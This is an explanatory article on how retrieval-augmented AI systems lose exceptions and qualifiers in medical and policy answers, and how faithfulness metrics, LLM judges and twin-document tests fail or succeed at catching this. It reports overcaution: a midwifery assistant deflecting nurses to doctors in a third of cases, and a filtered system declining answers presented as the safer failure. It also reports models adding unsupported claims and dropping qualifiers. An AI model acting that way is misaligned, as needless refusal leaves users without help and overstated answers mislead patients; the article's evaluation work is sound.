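Joren and colleagues used this check to sort the results of several 2024 models on three sets of questions. With insufficient context, the models often gave a wrong answer when they should have abstained, but they were also right in 35–62% of cases. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses on yes/no questions, and many came from memory. Retrieval also made the models abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without retrieval and on 19% with it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84% to 52%. Part of that drop is desirable, because the retrieved text answered some of the questions, but the researchers suspect that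 having any context makes a model more confident.

A context can meet the definition even when M's exception is missing. If someone asks "How much M should I take?" and the context contains the adult dose, then "20 mg twice a day" is a plausible answer and the context counts as sufficient. Joren and colleagues deliberately allow a sufficient context to contain an incorrect answer, because a live system has no correct answer to compare it with. A careful rater might object if the user mentions weak kidneys and the context doesn't. If the user doesn't mention them either, only someone with the leaflet would notice that the exception is missing.

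Refusing whenever the context is insufficient would throw away many correct answers, so Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence estimate and abstained when the combined score was low. This raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% among the questions the model answered. Training models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer worked less well, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

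*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a 2026 benchmark that grades evidence on five levels. Models tested on it answered too readily when the evidence conflicted. The paper also describes a study of small models in which an instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. Such an instruction may therefore be less effective for out-of-scope passages, which mislead because they look like evidence.

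A simpler option is to abstain when the retriever's similarity scores are low. In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) tested this for an assistant that answers nurse-midwives in Zanzibar from 87 medical guideline documents, using a small model that runs offline on an Android device. The strictest cutoff kept 11% of the retrieved passages. Only 41% of those were fully relevant, and the cutoff discarded three-quarters of the relevant passages. The scores predicted whether retrieval would improve an answer about as well as a coin toss, although Ren measured that with a different model and prompt.

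An incomplete context sometimes shows in the answer. When a query to the Zanzibar assistant described a pregnant woman with "severe nausea", the assistant retrieved a passage that named suitable drugs. When the same case was described as "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical term for severe vomiting in pregnancy, the assistant retrieved a definition and a study exercise, and recommended "an antiemetic" without naming one. A nurse can tell that this answer is incomplete, but the dose line for M produces a specific answer with a number, which gives the reader no such clue.

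### Answers that need a condition

If the exception does reach the model, the best reply usually includes it. Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Conditional QA*, built a test of this skill from 652 UK government policy pages. In one example, Ann's husband has died and she wants to know if she can get help with the funeral costs. The expected answer has two parts:

- yes, if she is arranging a funeral in the UK
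- no, if another close relative of her husband is in work

The policy also requires a particular relationship to the person who died. That isn't listed as a condition because this test only counts requirements that the user's description leaves open, and Ann has already mentioned her husband.

For a single answer, the score is:

score = (1 if the answer matches, otherwise 0) × F1 of the conditions

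F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of listed conditions that are required and recall R is the share of required conditions that the model listed. Suppose "20 mg twice a day" requires two conditions, one about kidneys and one about ibuprofen. A model that lists only the kidney condition has P = 1 and R = 1/2, so it scores 2/3. A model that lists both and adds two irrelevant ones has P = 1/2 and R = 1, so it also scores 2/3. The patient would much prefer the longer answer, because a missing condition could cause an overdose, while an irrelevant one wastes a few seconds.

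The best system in 2021 got 64.9% of the yes/no questions right, when answering "yes" every time would have got 62.2%. Systems scored highest on answers with conditions if they never listed a condition at all. In November 2026, Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, ran three current models on 285 of the questions:

| Model | Answer score | Score including conditions |
|---|---|---|
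| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 34.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 47.9% | 35.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.2% | 34.6% |

Every model received the full policy page, so none of these errors came from retrieval. The scores allow partial credit for questions with several answers, and each model had one attempt. Formatting explains some of the failures. Luna gave no usable answer to 24 questions, and Gemma gave none to 53. Xiao and Cai scored these questions as zero, whereas the official scoring program skips them. If they are skipped, Gemma's scores rise to 58.0% and 42.5%. Answers must also match the reference wording exactly, so a correct paraphrase can be marked wrong.

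Haiku dropped 24 points, but only 63 of the 285 questions (22.1%) have a condition in the reference answer. Getting all of those wrong would have lowered its score by at most 22.1 points, so it must also have added conditions to some answers that have none in the reference.

But the reference answers are sometimes wrong. In one question, an employer announces 25 redundancies without a full consultation, and an employee asks whether that is acceptable. The reference answer is an unconditional "yes", although the policy tells employers to always consult. A model that followed the policy would be marked wrong. Another reference answer lists people whom the question explicitly excluded. Xiao and Cai chose which cases to examine closely and used AI models to help review them, so their audit shows that such errors exist but not how common they are. The scores above are therefore a rough guide,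 and somewhat too pessimistic.

In *CONDAMBIGQA*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) study questions that have several correct answers because the user left something unsaid. In their example, the king of England in 1688 is James II under the condition "before the Glorious Revolution" and William III under the condition "after it". The test has 200 such questions, each with 20 retrieved Wikipedia passages. GPT-4o drafted the conditions, answers and citations for each question, and people corrected the drafts.

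Models that first identified the conditions and then answered did 20% better than with ordinary retrieval, and supplying the conditions added another 5%. This suggests adding one instruction to the pharmacy's prompt, telling the model to list everything in the context that limits the dose before it writes the answer. However, the annotators took their conditions from the 20 retrieved passages, so a condition that retrieval missed would normally be missing from the reference too. The test therefore measures how well a model uses the conditions that were retrieved.

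### Questions the documents cover only in part

Users often ask several things at once, and the context may cover only some of them. Mohammadi wrote five three-part questions on topics such as UK immigration and university admissions, and paired each with six selections of reference material. Some selections could lead the model to draw a conclusion the text does not support. For example, one states that a visa applicant must pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same access to healthcare, but not what the surcharge covers. The model might add that healthcare is then free for everyone.

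Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much older Llama 3.1 8B answered each of the 30 cases five times. When the prompt only described the text as reference material, Haiku made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama did so for 90%. These rates fell to 0% and 6% when the prompt included one more sentence, which told the models to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something. Llama then withheld 7% of the answers that the material did support, while Haiku withheld none.

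Most of the remaining errors were dropped qualifiers. In one case, the material said that most programmes require a language score of 6.5, but the model told the user that "the score needed is 6.5". In another, "Many job sites prohibit bots" became a plain "no". The instruction therefore works well when the model can detect that the material lacks information, but it doesn't stop the model from overstating a claim that the material does contain.

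It is unclear how often these errors occur. Haiku 4.5, as the judge, flagged an added or strengthened claim in 2% of Haiku's answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 17% and 19% of the same answers. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts by hand and agreed with the two judges on only 20 and 22, partly because it is hard to tell a close paraphrase from a slight exaggeration. This is a small pilot by one person, but the instruction is easy to copy and had a very large effect on gap-filling.

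### Four ways to respond

A system that may be missing a condition can answer plainly, state the condition, ask the user for more information, or abstain. Suppose 1,000 people ask the pharmacy how much M to take, and 50 of them have kidney function below 30 ml/min:

| Response | Reply | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answer plainly | "20 mg twice a day." | 50 people are told to take double their proper dose |
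| State the condition | "20 mg twice a day, or 10 mg twice a day if your kidney function is below 30 ml/min." | Everyone reads a longer answer, and some don't know their kidney function |
| Ask | "Do you know your kidney function?" | Everyone has an extra step before getting a dose |
| Abstain | "Please ask a pharmacist." | 1,000 people have to look elsewhere, though the standard dose is right for 950 of them |

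Stating the condition is the best choice here, but the model can do this only if it has the kidney rule or has learned that such rules are common. Stating conditions also works less well as their number grows, because a worried patient reading an accurate reply with ten exceptions may miss the one that matters.

Asking the user works better when there are many conditions, because the user needs to see only the branch that applies. But it has the same weakness, since a model that has never received the kidney rule has little reason to ask about kidneys. Li and colleagues object that a model's questions reflect its own assumptions and can steer users towards an interpretation they didn't intend. It is also hard to define when a system should ask. In ShARC, an older test in which systems may reply with a follow-up question, Xiao and Cai found two records that look identical to the model, although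 the expected response is "No" for one and a question for the other. None of the studies in this section measured how many users give up when a system asks them something.

The cost of abstaining is better known. Wang and colleagues repeated their test with an instruction to use only applicable context, add nothing from outside knowledge, and otherwise choose "Insufficient information":

| | Original prompt | With the instruction |
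|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope passage: wrong answer it supports | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| Out-of-scope passage: right answer | 56.8% | 7.0% |
| Out-of-scope passage: abstained | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| Correct passage: right answer | 98.7% | 91.3% |

With an out-of-scope passage, the models lost about 3.5 right answers for every wrong one they avoided. Those right answers came from memory and had no support in the passage, so a pharmacy would probably prefer to lose them. The result in the last row is harder to defend, because accuracy fell by seven points even though the correct passage was in the prompt.

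In tests on 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, the original version of the Zanzibar assistant deflected 32.7% of the time, typically by recommending a doctor to the nurse treating the patient. Ren wrote a new prompt that addresses the user as a clinician and requires concrete first steps before any referral. Deflections fell to 3.2%, and the answers contained 28% of the key facts that experts expected, up from 14%.

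The new prompt removed about 92 deflections but added about nine potentially harmful answers, raising their share from 12.8% to 15.7%. A judge model also flagged one answer as dangerous, but a second model classified it as standard first aid for choking.

To test how closely the model kept to its sources, Ren gave it ideal passages for 2,989 questions. Under the new prompt, answers with unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55, while answers that contradicted the passages fell from 51 to 44. Together, these errors rose from 2.6% to 3.3% of answers. These are minimum counts because the automated detector missed some errors. The increase is small compared with the fall in deflections, but many of the nurses the assistant is meant for lack midwifery training to international standards. They have more to gain from a concrete answer but may also be less able to spot a wrong one.

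The same prompt was much riskier with another small model, Gemma 3n, whose dangerous answers on the Kenyan cases rose from 4 to 11. One answer recommended a tenth of the proper penicillin dose for syphilis. A prompt that is safe with one model therefore needs retesting when the developer switches to another. AI models made all of these safety judgments, and the assistant is a research prototype that has not been field-tested.

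### Google's liver test ranges

In January 2026, a Guardian investigation found a case in public use that closely resembles that of medicine M. *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) reported that Google's AI Overviews had given misleading information about liver function tests. People who searched for the normal range for liver blood tests saw lists of numbers with "no accounting for nationality, sex, ethnicity or age" (the Guardian, quoted in Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews*).

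This is a lost scope condition, because a range can be correct for one group and wrong for another. Someone with serious liver disease could compare their result with the wrong range and conclude that they are healthy. The summaries also did not warn that people with normal results can still need urgent treatment for liver disease, an omission that Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, pointed out in eWeek's *Google Scales Back AI Search Summaries Following Health Risk Backlash*. The summaries put the numbers in bold, which made it easier to overlook that the ranges might not apply.

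Google removed the Overviews for two of the searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". A spokesperson said the company doesn't comment on individual removals but acts when summaries lack context or break its policies, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Google also said it makes "broad improvements", but Android Authority's *Google AI Overviews pulled over wrong medical advice* notes that a slightly different search, "lft reference range", still produced a summary. Blocking particular searches leaves the cause in place, as if the pharmacy blocked "How much M should I take?" but still answered "M dose".

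The charity, now called Liver UK, joined Macmillan, Cancer Research UK and others in November 2026 in an open letter to the UK's minister for AI. The letter asked for safety standards for AI-generated health information and monitoring of its effects on patients (Liver UK, 2026).

People outside Google cannot tell which stage lost the conditions. The web pages may have listed ranges without them, retrieval may have dropped a column heading or footnote that contained them, or the model may have received the full table and omitted them when it wrote a shorter one. Outsiders can read the summary and open its links, but to distinguish these explanations they would also need the exact text the model received.

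## Why faithfulness scores pass misleading answers

Unlike outsiders, the pharmacy's developers can log the exact text the model received and score each answer against it. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output, usually does the scoring. The dose-only reply about M can still get top scores on the standard metrics.

### Four standard metrics

Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, describe four metrics that companies have widely adopted. One of them is faithfulness:

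faithfulness = claims in the answer that the context supports / all claims in the answer

The judge splits the answer into claims and checks each one against the context. In an example from Ragas, the context describes Einstein as German-born and gives his birth date as 14 March 1879. An answer that he was born in Germany on 20 March scores 1/2, because the context supports only one of its two claims.

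Context recall starts from a reference answer, which someone has to prepare in advance. Ragas' *Context Recall* defines it as:

context recall = claims in the reference answer that the context supports / all claims in the reference answer

Context precision measures how relevant the retrieved chunks are, with more weight on the top of the list. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a directory from an intergovernmental body, gives this formula for the top K chunks:

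context precision = Σ (precision at k × relevance at k) / number of relevant chunks in the top K

Relevance at k is 1 if the kth chunk is relevant and 0 if not, and precision at k is the fraction of the first k chunks that are relevant. If the retriever returns two chunks and only the second is relevant, the score is 1/2.

For answer relevancy, a model reads the answer and writes several questions that it could be answering. As Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations*, the documentation of a monitoring service, explains, the score is the average cosine similarity between those questions and the user's:

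answer relevancy = (cos(q, q₁) + … + cos(q, qₙ)) / n

| Metric | What it compares | Needs a reference answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | the answer with the context | no |
| Context recall | the reference answer with the context | always |
| Context precision | each chunk with the reference answer, or with the system's own answer | only in the first version |
| Answer relevancy | the user's question with questions written from the answer | no |

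None of the four compares the system's answer with the reference answer.

### Scoring the answers about M

If the retriever found only M's dose line, the scores depend on how the tool treats a claim that the context doesn't mention. Ragas counts it as unsupported. DeepEval, another popular tool, accepts any claim that the context doesn't contradict by default, according to its documentation page *Faithfulness*.

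| Answer | Ragas | DeepEval |
|---|---|---|
| "20 mg twice a day" | 1/1 = 1.0 | 1/1 = 1.0 |
| The same, plus the correct kidney rule from the model's training | 1/2 = 0.5 | 2/2 = 1.0 |
| The same, plus an invented claim that alcohol is safe with M | 1/2 = 0.5 | 2/2 = 1.0 |
| "30 mg once a day" | 0/1 = 0 | 0/1 = 0 |

Ragas scores the misleading answer higher than the correct one, and gives the correct one the same score as a dangerous invention. DeepEval doesn't penalise the kidney rule, provided the judge doesn't read the lower dose as contradicting the adult dose, but it doesn't penalise the claim about alcohol either. However, the FAQ on the same DeepEval page describes the stricter rule, which counts a true claim as unfaithful if it is missing from the context. A developer should therefore test how the tool scores a claim that the context doesn't mention before relying on the score.

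Badagi and colleagues illustrate a faithfulness failure with a very similar case. A pharmaceutical assistant retrieves dosage guidelines, and the model adds a warning, found in none of the retrieved documents, about when not to take the drug. They call the warning fabricated clinical information and blame the model, which is correct if the warning is false. But if it is in a part of the leaflet that the retriever missed, retrieval is at fault, and a stricter prompt would remove a warning that could protect the patient. The faithfulness score is the same in both cases because it only measures whether the retrieved documents support the answer.

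Faithfulness is meant to catch invented claims, and under Ragas' rule it does. It also needs no reference answer, so a deployer can run it on live questions. Discouraging warnings from memory is reasonable too, because the model may misremember them and the user has no source to check. These are good reasons to keep the metric, but not to use it to choose between systems. In Mohammadi's pilot, an instruction to answer only from the supplied material nearly eliminated gap-filling. The same instruction could raise M's score from 0.5 to 1.0 by removing a correct warning.

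Context recall can catch the missing kidney rule. If the reference answer gives both the normal dose and the reduced one, the retrieved context supports only one of the two claims, and recall is 0.5. Badagi and colleagues give a similar example, in which a question about eligibility depends on four conditions and the retriever finds two. But this works only if the reference answer includes the exception, because recall is 1.0 when the reference answer was written from the dose line alone.

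Context precision doesn't reveal the missing kidney rule, because its denominator counts only the relevant chunks that the retriever returned. If the retriever returns the dose line first and no kidney rule, precision is 1.0. Ragas' *Context Precision* describes a version without a reference answer, which compares each chunk with the system's own response. This version can penalise the better retriever. If that retriever ranks the kidney rule first and the dose second, but the model reports only the dose, a judge could mark the kidney rule as irrelevant, which would lower precision to 1/2.

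Answer relevancy can also favour the misleading reply. If the user asks only "How much M should I take?", a model asked to write a question from the answer "20 mg twice a day" will probably write almost the same one. If the answer includes the kidney rule, the model may also write questions about kidneys, which are less similar to the user's and so lower the score.

If the kidney rule does reach the model but the model leaves it out of the reply, context recall is also 1.0, because it measures only what the retriever found. A lenient judge would then give the reply high scores on all four metrics. In Badagi and colleagues' diagnostic table, four high scores mean that the system is performing well.

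### What the scores do in practice

In May 2026, Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared five ways of retrieving passages from a collection of 40,181 passages from medical research. They kept everything else the same and used DeepEval to score the answers to 250 questions:

| Retrieval | Context precision | Context recall | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy |
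|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 0.809 | 0.887 | 0.897 | 0.695 |
| Embedding and keyword search | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.696 |
| Embedding search and a reranker | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.902 | 0.701 |
| Several rewordings of the question | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.897 | 0.680 |
| MMR, which favours varied passages | 0.824 | 0.775 | 0.893 | 0.658 |
| No retrieval | 0 | 0 | 0.978 | 0.287 |

Replacing plain embedding search with MMR lowered context recall by 11 points, so the model received less of the evidence it needed. But faithfulness fell by only 0.004, well within the margin of error. A developer who tracked only faithfulness would not have noticed the loss.

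The system that retrieved nothing got the highest faithfulness score, 0.978, because DeepEval counts a claim as faithful unless the context contradicts it, and an empty context can't contradict anything. Ragas counts a claim as faithful only if the context supports it, so the same answers would score close to zero under its rule.

Bal and Puhan identify the artefact and warn against reporting faithfulness without precision and recall. They also credit their instruction not to add outside information with preventing hallucination under every retrieval strategy. The instruction may have worked, but the scores are weak evidence that it did, because the judge would also have passed an invented claim on a subject the passages didn't mention. GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, both wrote and graded the answers, so we can't infer much about current systems from the exact scores. The artefact comes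 from the grading rule, so a better judge that followed the rule would produce it too.

A composite score averages the four metrics, and the best strategy scored 0.827. If the dose-only reply about M scored 0.5 on context recall and 1.0 on the other three metrics, its composite score would be 0.875, which is higher.

Faithfulness can also rank systems in the opposite order from completeness. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, report on a competition in which each of 47 scientific questions came with ten documents, some of them irrelevant. They measured faithfulness with Ragas, and the organisers measured how many nuggets from a hidden set of correct answers each system covered:

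| System | Faithfulness | Nuggets covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B with filters for weak evidence | 0.784 | 15.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.741 | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.559 | 30.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.553 | 44.3% |

Michaels and Johnson conclude that the two larger models answered mostly from memory, and they recommend metrics that reward strict grounding. Their filtered system sometimes declined to answer. They consider this the safer failure, though it lowered the system's answer relevancy and its similarity to the correct answers. But in this comparison, choosing the most faithful system would mean choosing the one with the least complete answers.

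The comparison is rough because the larger models received the full text of all ten documents, while Gemma received selected chunks. The judge was also a single model that nobody had calibrated against human judgments, and it may have missed support for some claims in such long texts.

### Asking a judge what is missing

A natural remedy is to give the judge the complete source and ask whether the answer omits anything important. In August 2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reported a test of this on a related task. AI scribes draft a medical note from a recorded consultation, and an LLM judge compares the note with the transcript. The transcript corresponds to M's leaflet and the note to the pipeline's answer. Because the judge had the complete transcript, it should have been able to find omissions.

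The researchers first considered using clinicians' notes as the answer key. All 98 notes they audited differed materially from their transcripts, with an average of 10.7 material discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind in the first collection. Experts who write reference answers about M could similarly leave out the kidney rule, and context recall would then miss it too.

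They therefore built their own key from the transcripts and made pairs of notes, one complete and one with a single error. In 293 pairs the error was a missing fact, and in 202 it was an added or altered one. They scored each judge by its paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = share of pairs where the flawed note scores lower + ½ × share of ties

One judge scored the flawed note lower in 27% of the omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%. Counting each tie as half, its result is 0.27 + 0.315, or about 0.585, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip.

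The main test used eight versions of the judge. They differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it graded each note once or eight times. Paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

A deployer has only one version of each note, so they can't compare it with a complete copy. Two of the judges flagged 40–42% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the complete ones. The other six flagged fewer than 10% of the notes with omissions, and flagged complete notes about as often.

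Rewording the question helped only a little. The researchers' production grader, which is told not to count omissions as errors, flagged 16.4% of the notes with omissions. Deleting that instruction lowered the figure to 13.1%, and replacing it with one to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. All three versions flagged 12.1% of the complete notes.

The likely reason is that "is anything missing?" gives the judge nothing specific to look up. If a note has the wrong dose, the judge can check it against the transcript, but to notice a missing dose, it has to work out from the transcript what the note should contain and then search for each item. A request for one overall score doesn't make it do this.

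The difficulty also arises outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models poems, number sequences and code changes, each with a copy missing about a tenth of its lines or numbers, and asked what had been deleted. The best model reached an F1 score of 71.2%, although a simple program that compares the texts line by line would get everything right.

Models found additions much more easily than deletions. Three models detected foreign lines inserted into the poems with F1 scores of nearly 99.5%, but the same models scored 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% on deleted lines. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may struggle to detect a single sentence missing from a leaflet.

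Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the other tokens in its input as it processes each one. A deleted line leaves no tokens to weigh. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" in each gap, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also makes the task easier in other ways. Markers can't repair a pipeline, since placing them requires knowing where the gaps are.

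All 14 models date from early 2025 or earlier, and current ones would very likely do better on such simple deletions. The clinical study is more recent, but its main judge ran without step-by-step reasoning, a setting deployers might choose to save money. Turning reasoning on raised one judge's paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. When asked for a single score, a Gemini judge, which can't run with reasoning turned off, flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of complete ones. The weakness therefore depends partly on the model and its settings.

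### Checking one fact at a time

The clinical researchers got better results by replacing the open question with many small ones. Their pipeline works in four steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript, without access to the note. The average was 39 facts.
2. A second check removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. A judge marks each fact as fully, partly or not at all present in the note.
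4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. The researchers also tested a single prompt, written by an optimisation program, that tells the model to list the facts and check them all in one response. When allowed to reason, the model flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. The single prompt cost about $0.05 per note, compared with $0.45 for the pipeline, but it returned only a score, while the pipeline named the missing fact.

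Both methods still miss most omissions. They do better on critical facts, where the pipeline catches 39.7% of omissions and the single prompt catches 58.9%. In an earlier study cited in the paper, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught roughly a quarter to a third of planted errors and about the same share of omissions.

The list of facts accounts for only part of the improvement. On a subset of the notes, a judge that gave one overall score had a paired discrimination of 0.570 on omissions. Adding the list to its prompt raised this to 0.634, and judging each fact in a similar list separately raised it to 0.786.

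The rule for combining the verdicts matters as much as the verdicts themselves. Coverage averaged over all the facts was 0.953 for complete notes and 0.929 for notes with an omission, because one missing fact in about 38 barely changes an average. With the threshold set to flag 2.1% of complete notes, the average caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% from the same verdicts. Context recall is also an average, so a developer should look at which claims are missing as well as the score.

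Checking for missing facts can't replace checking for false ones. The pipeline's coverage score had a paired discrimination of only 0.661 for added or altered content, because an invented sentence doesn't remove any fact from the note. The single prompt handled both kinds of error and scored 0.978 on the same pairs.

False-alarm rates rose sharply on 261 real notes from commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a known omission, but also 22.4% of those in which reviewers had found no error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these alarms may be correct, since real notes often lack several facts and the reviewers could have missed some. After the researchers reset the prompt's threshold for these notes, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with a known omission and 5.2% of those with no error found. Anyone deploying it would also have to set the threshold on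 their own data. The researchers sell evaluation tools and designed the pipeline, but they have released the benchmark, the prompts and the judgements on the benchmark.

For medicine M, the list of facts has to come from the whole leaflet, because a list made from the retrieved context would contain the dose and nothing about kidneys, and the misleading reply would pass again. The checker must also identify which facts matter to the question, since a reply about the dose doesn't need to give the storage temperature. When the clinical researchers extended their rule from critical facts to less important ones, it caught 59.0% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the complete notes.

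## Testing the whole system against the source documents

Faithfulness scores compare the answer with the text the retriever returned, so they can't reveal a qualifier the retriever missed. To test for this, a team can start from the source documents. They pick an exception in a leaflet, ask a question whose right answer depends on it, and check whether the reply takes it into account. They then change the exception in a copy of the leaflet and ask again. If the pipeline uses the exception, its answer should change.

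### The twin-document test

A team could run this test in six steps:

1. Take a sample of documents and list their qualifiers, including negations, exceptions, age limits, dates and footnotes.
2. Rank the qualifiers by how badly a user could be hurt if the answer left them out.
3. For each qualifier, write a question whose right answer depends on it.
4. Make a twin of the document that differs only in that qualifier, which is either missing or reversed.
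5. Build separate search indexes for the original and the twin, each with the rest of the collection.
6. Run the full pipeline on both and compare each answer with the version of the document behind it.

The rest of the collection has to be in both indexes because M's chunks compete with chunks from other leaflets. The twin must stay out of the live service, where someone could follow a reversed safety rule and be injured.

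Ranking by harm needs written criteria. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two models graded the importance of the same clinical details without a rubric. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models that used a rubric reached 0.66, although the models and the details had also changed. An outside clinician who applied the rubric to 12 findings gave nine the same grade and was one grade off on the other three.

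Deleting a 20-token sentence moves every later boundary between fixed-size chunks by 20 tokens, which can change the answer for reasons unrelated to the qualifier. Replacing the sentence with a neutral one of the same length avoids this. It also keeps the rest of the text in the same position, which matters because models don't use all parts of a text equally. *RAG-Stress* (2026) describes a test that edits one statement to support a wrong answer. On average, models adopted the wrong answer most often when the statement was at the end of the text and least often when it was in the middle.

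### Medicine M and its twins

In one twin of M's leaflet, a neutral sentence about swallowing tablets replaces the kidney rule. In the other, the rule becomes "If kidney function is below 30 ml/min, do not change the dose". The team asks two questions, because some users know their kidney function and others don't mention it:

| Leaflet | "My kidney function is 25 ml/min. How much M should I take?" | "How much M should I take?" |
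|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 mg twice a day | 20 mg twice a day, or 10 mg twice a day below 30 ml/min |
| Rule removed | 20 mg twice a day is the adult dose, but the leaflet has no advice about kidneys | 20 mg twice a day |
| Rule reversed | 20 mg twice a day | 20 mg twice a day |

For the user at 25 ml/min, the answers from the original and the reversed twin can form four patterns:

| Original | Rule reversed | Likely explanation |
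|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 20 mg | The pipeline uses the rule |
| 20 mg | 20 mg | The rule has no effect, and the user gets double the right dose |
| 10 mg | 10 mg | The lower dose comes from the model's training or from another document |
| 20 mg | 10 mg | The answers vary between runs, so the team should repeat the test |

An ordinary test with an answer key would catch the misleading dose in the second row. But it would mark the third row correct, because 10 mg is the right answer for the original leaflet. The twin shows that this answer doesn't depend on the leaflet, so it might not change if the manufacturer revised the rule.

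The team should also edit something irrelevant, such as the storage temperature, and check that the dose in the answer stays the same. Otherwise, the team could mistake random variation in the answers for an effect of the qualifier.

### Metamorphic testing and MeTMaP

Comparing answers before and after a controlled change is called metamorphic testing. Software engineers use it when they don't know the correct answer. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 0.7, but it must equal the sine of π − 0.7. If a program gives different results for the two, at least one is wrong.

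Let y be the pipeline's answer from the original documents and y′ its answer from the edited ones. Two relations are useful here:

- If the edit doesn't matter to the question, y′ should mean the same as y.
- If the edit changes the right answer, y′ should differ from y and agree with the edited document.

Getting different answers from the two versions doesn't show that either answer is correct. A pipeline could answer 20 mg from the original leaflet and 10 mg from the reversed twin and be wrong both times, so the twin test still needs an expected answer for each version. But a team could check only whether the answer changes across thousands of leaflet pairs, and have people review the cases where it doesn't.

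*MeTMaP* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applied metamorphic testing to the embedding search inside these pipelines. Each test has a base sentence, a rewording with the same meaning, and a third sentence that looks more like the base but means something else. In one test, the base is "I appreciate it, that is good to know", the rewording is "It is a pleasure to know that", and the third sentence begins "I do not appreciate it". The search is correct if it places the rewording closer to the base than the third sentence.

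The researchers defined eight relations. Six change individual words by swapping their order, replacing an object, an action or a number, adding a negative, or deleting words. The other two use errors from translating a sentence back and forth and broken inferences between sentences. The researchers tried 203 combinations of 29 embedding models and seven ways of measuring distance, with 5,000 tests for each relation.

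The best of the 203 combinations was correct in 41.51% of tests, and 120 scored below 20%, whereas guessing would score 50%. The scores are low because the near-copies were designed to share more wording with the base than the rewordings do. When the wrong sentence was unrelated, 177 combinations scored above 95%. A cross-encoder was correct in 89% of tests even with the near-copies.

Three people checked 800 of the tests and found that 86.5% met the design requirements. However, the deletion tests are an imperfect model of a lost exception. In one, the near-copy leaves out the year in which an athlete started 16 games, which makes the sentence vaguer but still true, whereas removing "only above 40 kg" from M's dose table would make a limited claim too broad.

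MeTMaP tests only vector matching, on embedding models from 2023 or earlier. It doesn't split a document, rerank passages or write an answer, so a poor score doesn't show how many users a complete pipeline would mislead.

### Tests of complete pipelines

In the closest precedent for the twin-document test, *When Knowledge Changes* (July 2026), Kim, Pasini and Tonella edited documents, rebuilt the index and compared the pipeline's answers before and after. They also made some edits directly to the retrieved text. Their 11 kinds of change included typos, irrelevant sentences, contradictory passages, different chunk boundaries and a different embedding model. With 300 questions from each of five datasets, these changes produced 28,500 tests.

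The answers broke the expected relation in 4.9–10.2% of cases on average, depending on the dataset and on whether the change came before or after retrieval. Contradictory passages led to the highest rates, 11.5–27.6%. In one case, the pipeline correctly answered that a runner's main obstacle in marathon training was a minor ankle sprain. Shifting the chunk boundaries, without changing the text, changed the answer to balancing training with a full-time job.

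Editing the retrieved text takes less work than rebuilding the index, but it finds different faults. On four of the five datasets, only 12–18% of the faults found by either approach were found by both. A team that only edits the retrieved text would not learn whether the retriever can find M's kidney rule.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about lost exceptions. None of the 11 changes deletes a qualifier, and Kim and colleagues kept only questions that the model got wrong without documents and the pipeline got right with them. That filter makes sense for studying the effect of later changes, but it would discard M's kidney question if the pipeline had missed the rule from the start. A team looking for lost qualifiers should keep those failures. It can still run each question without documents to identify answers that come from the model's memory.

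The pipeline in this study also passed only one chunk to the model by default. A system that passes ten or twenty would probably be less sensitive to a shifted boundary.

Automated tools can generate much of a test set, but their expected answers may omit the same information the pipeline omits. *RAG-TESTER* (Maiztegui, Ayerdi et al., 2026) describes a tool that divides each document into sections and has a language model write one question and its expected answer from each section. If a section contained M's dose but not the kidney rule, the expected answer would leave out the rule too, and the pipeline could give the misleading answer and still pass the test.

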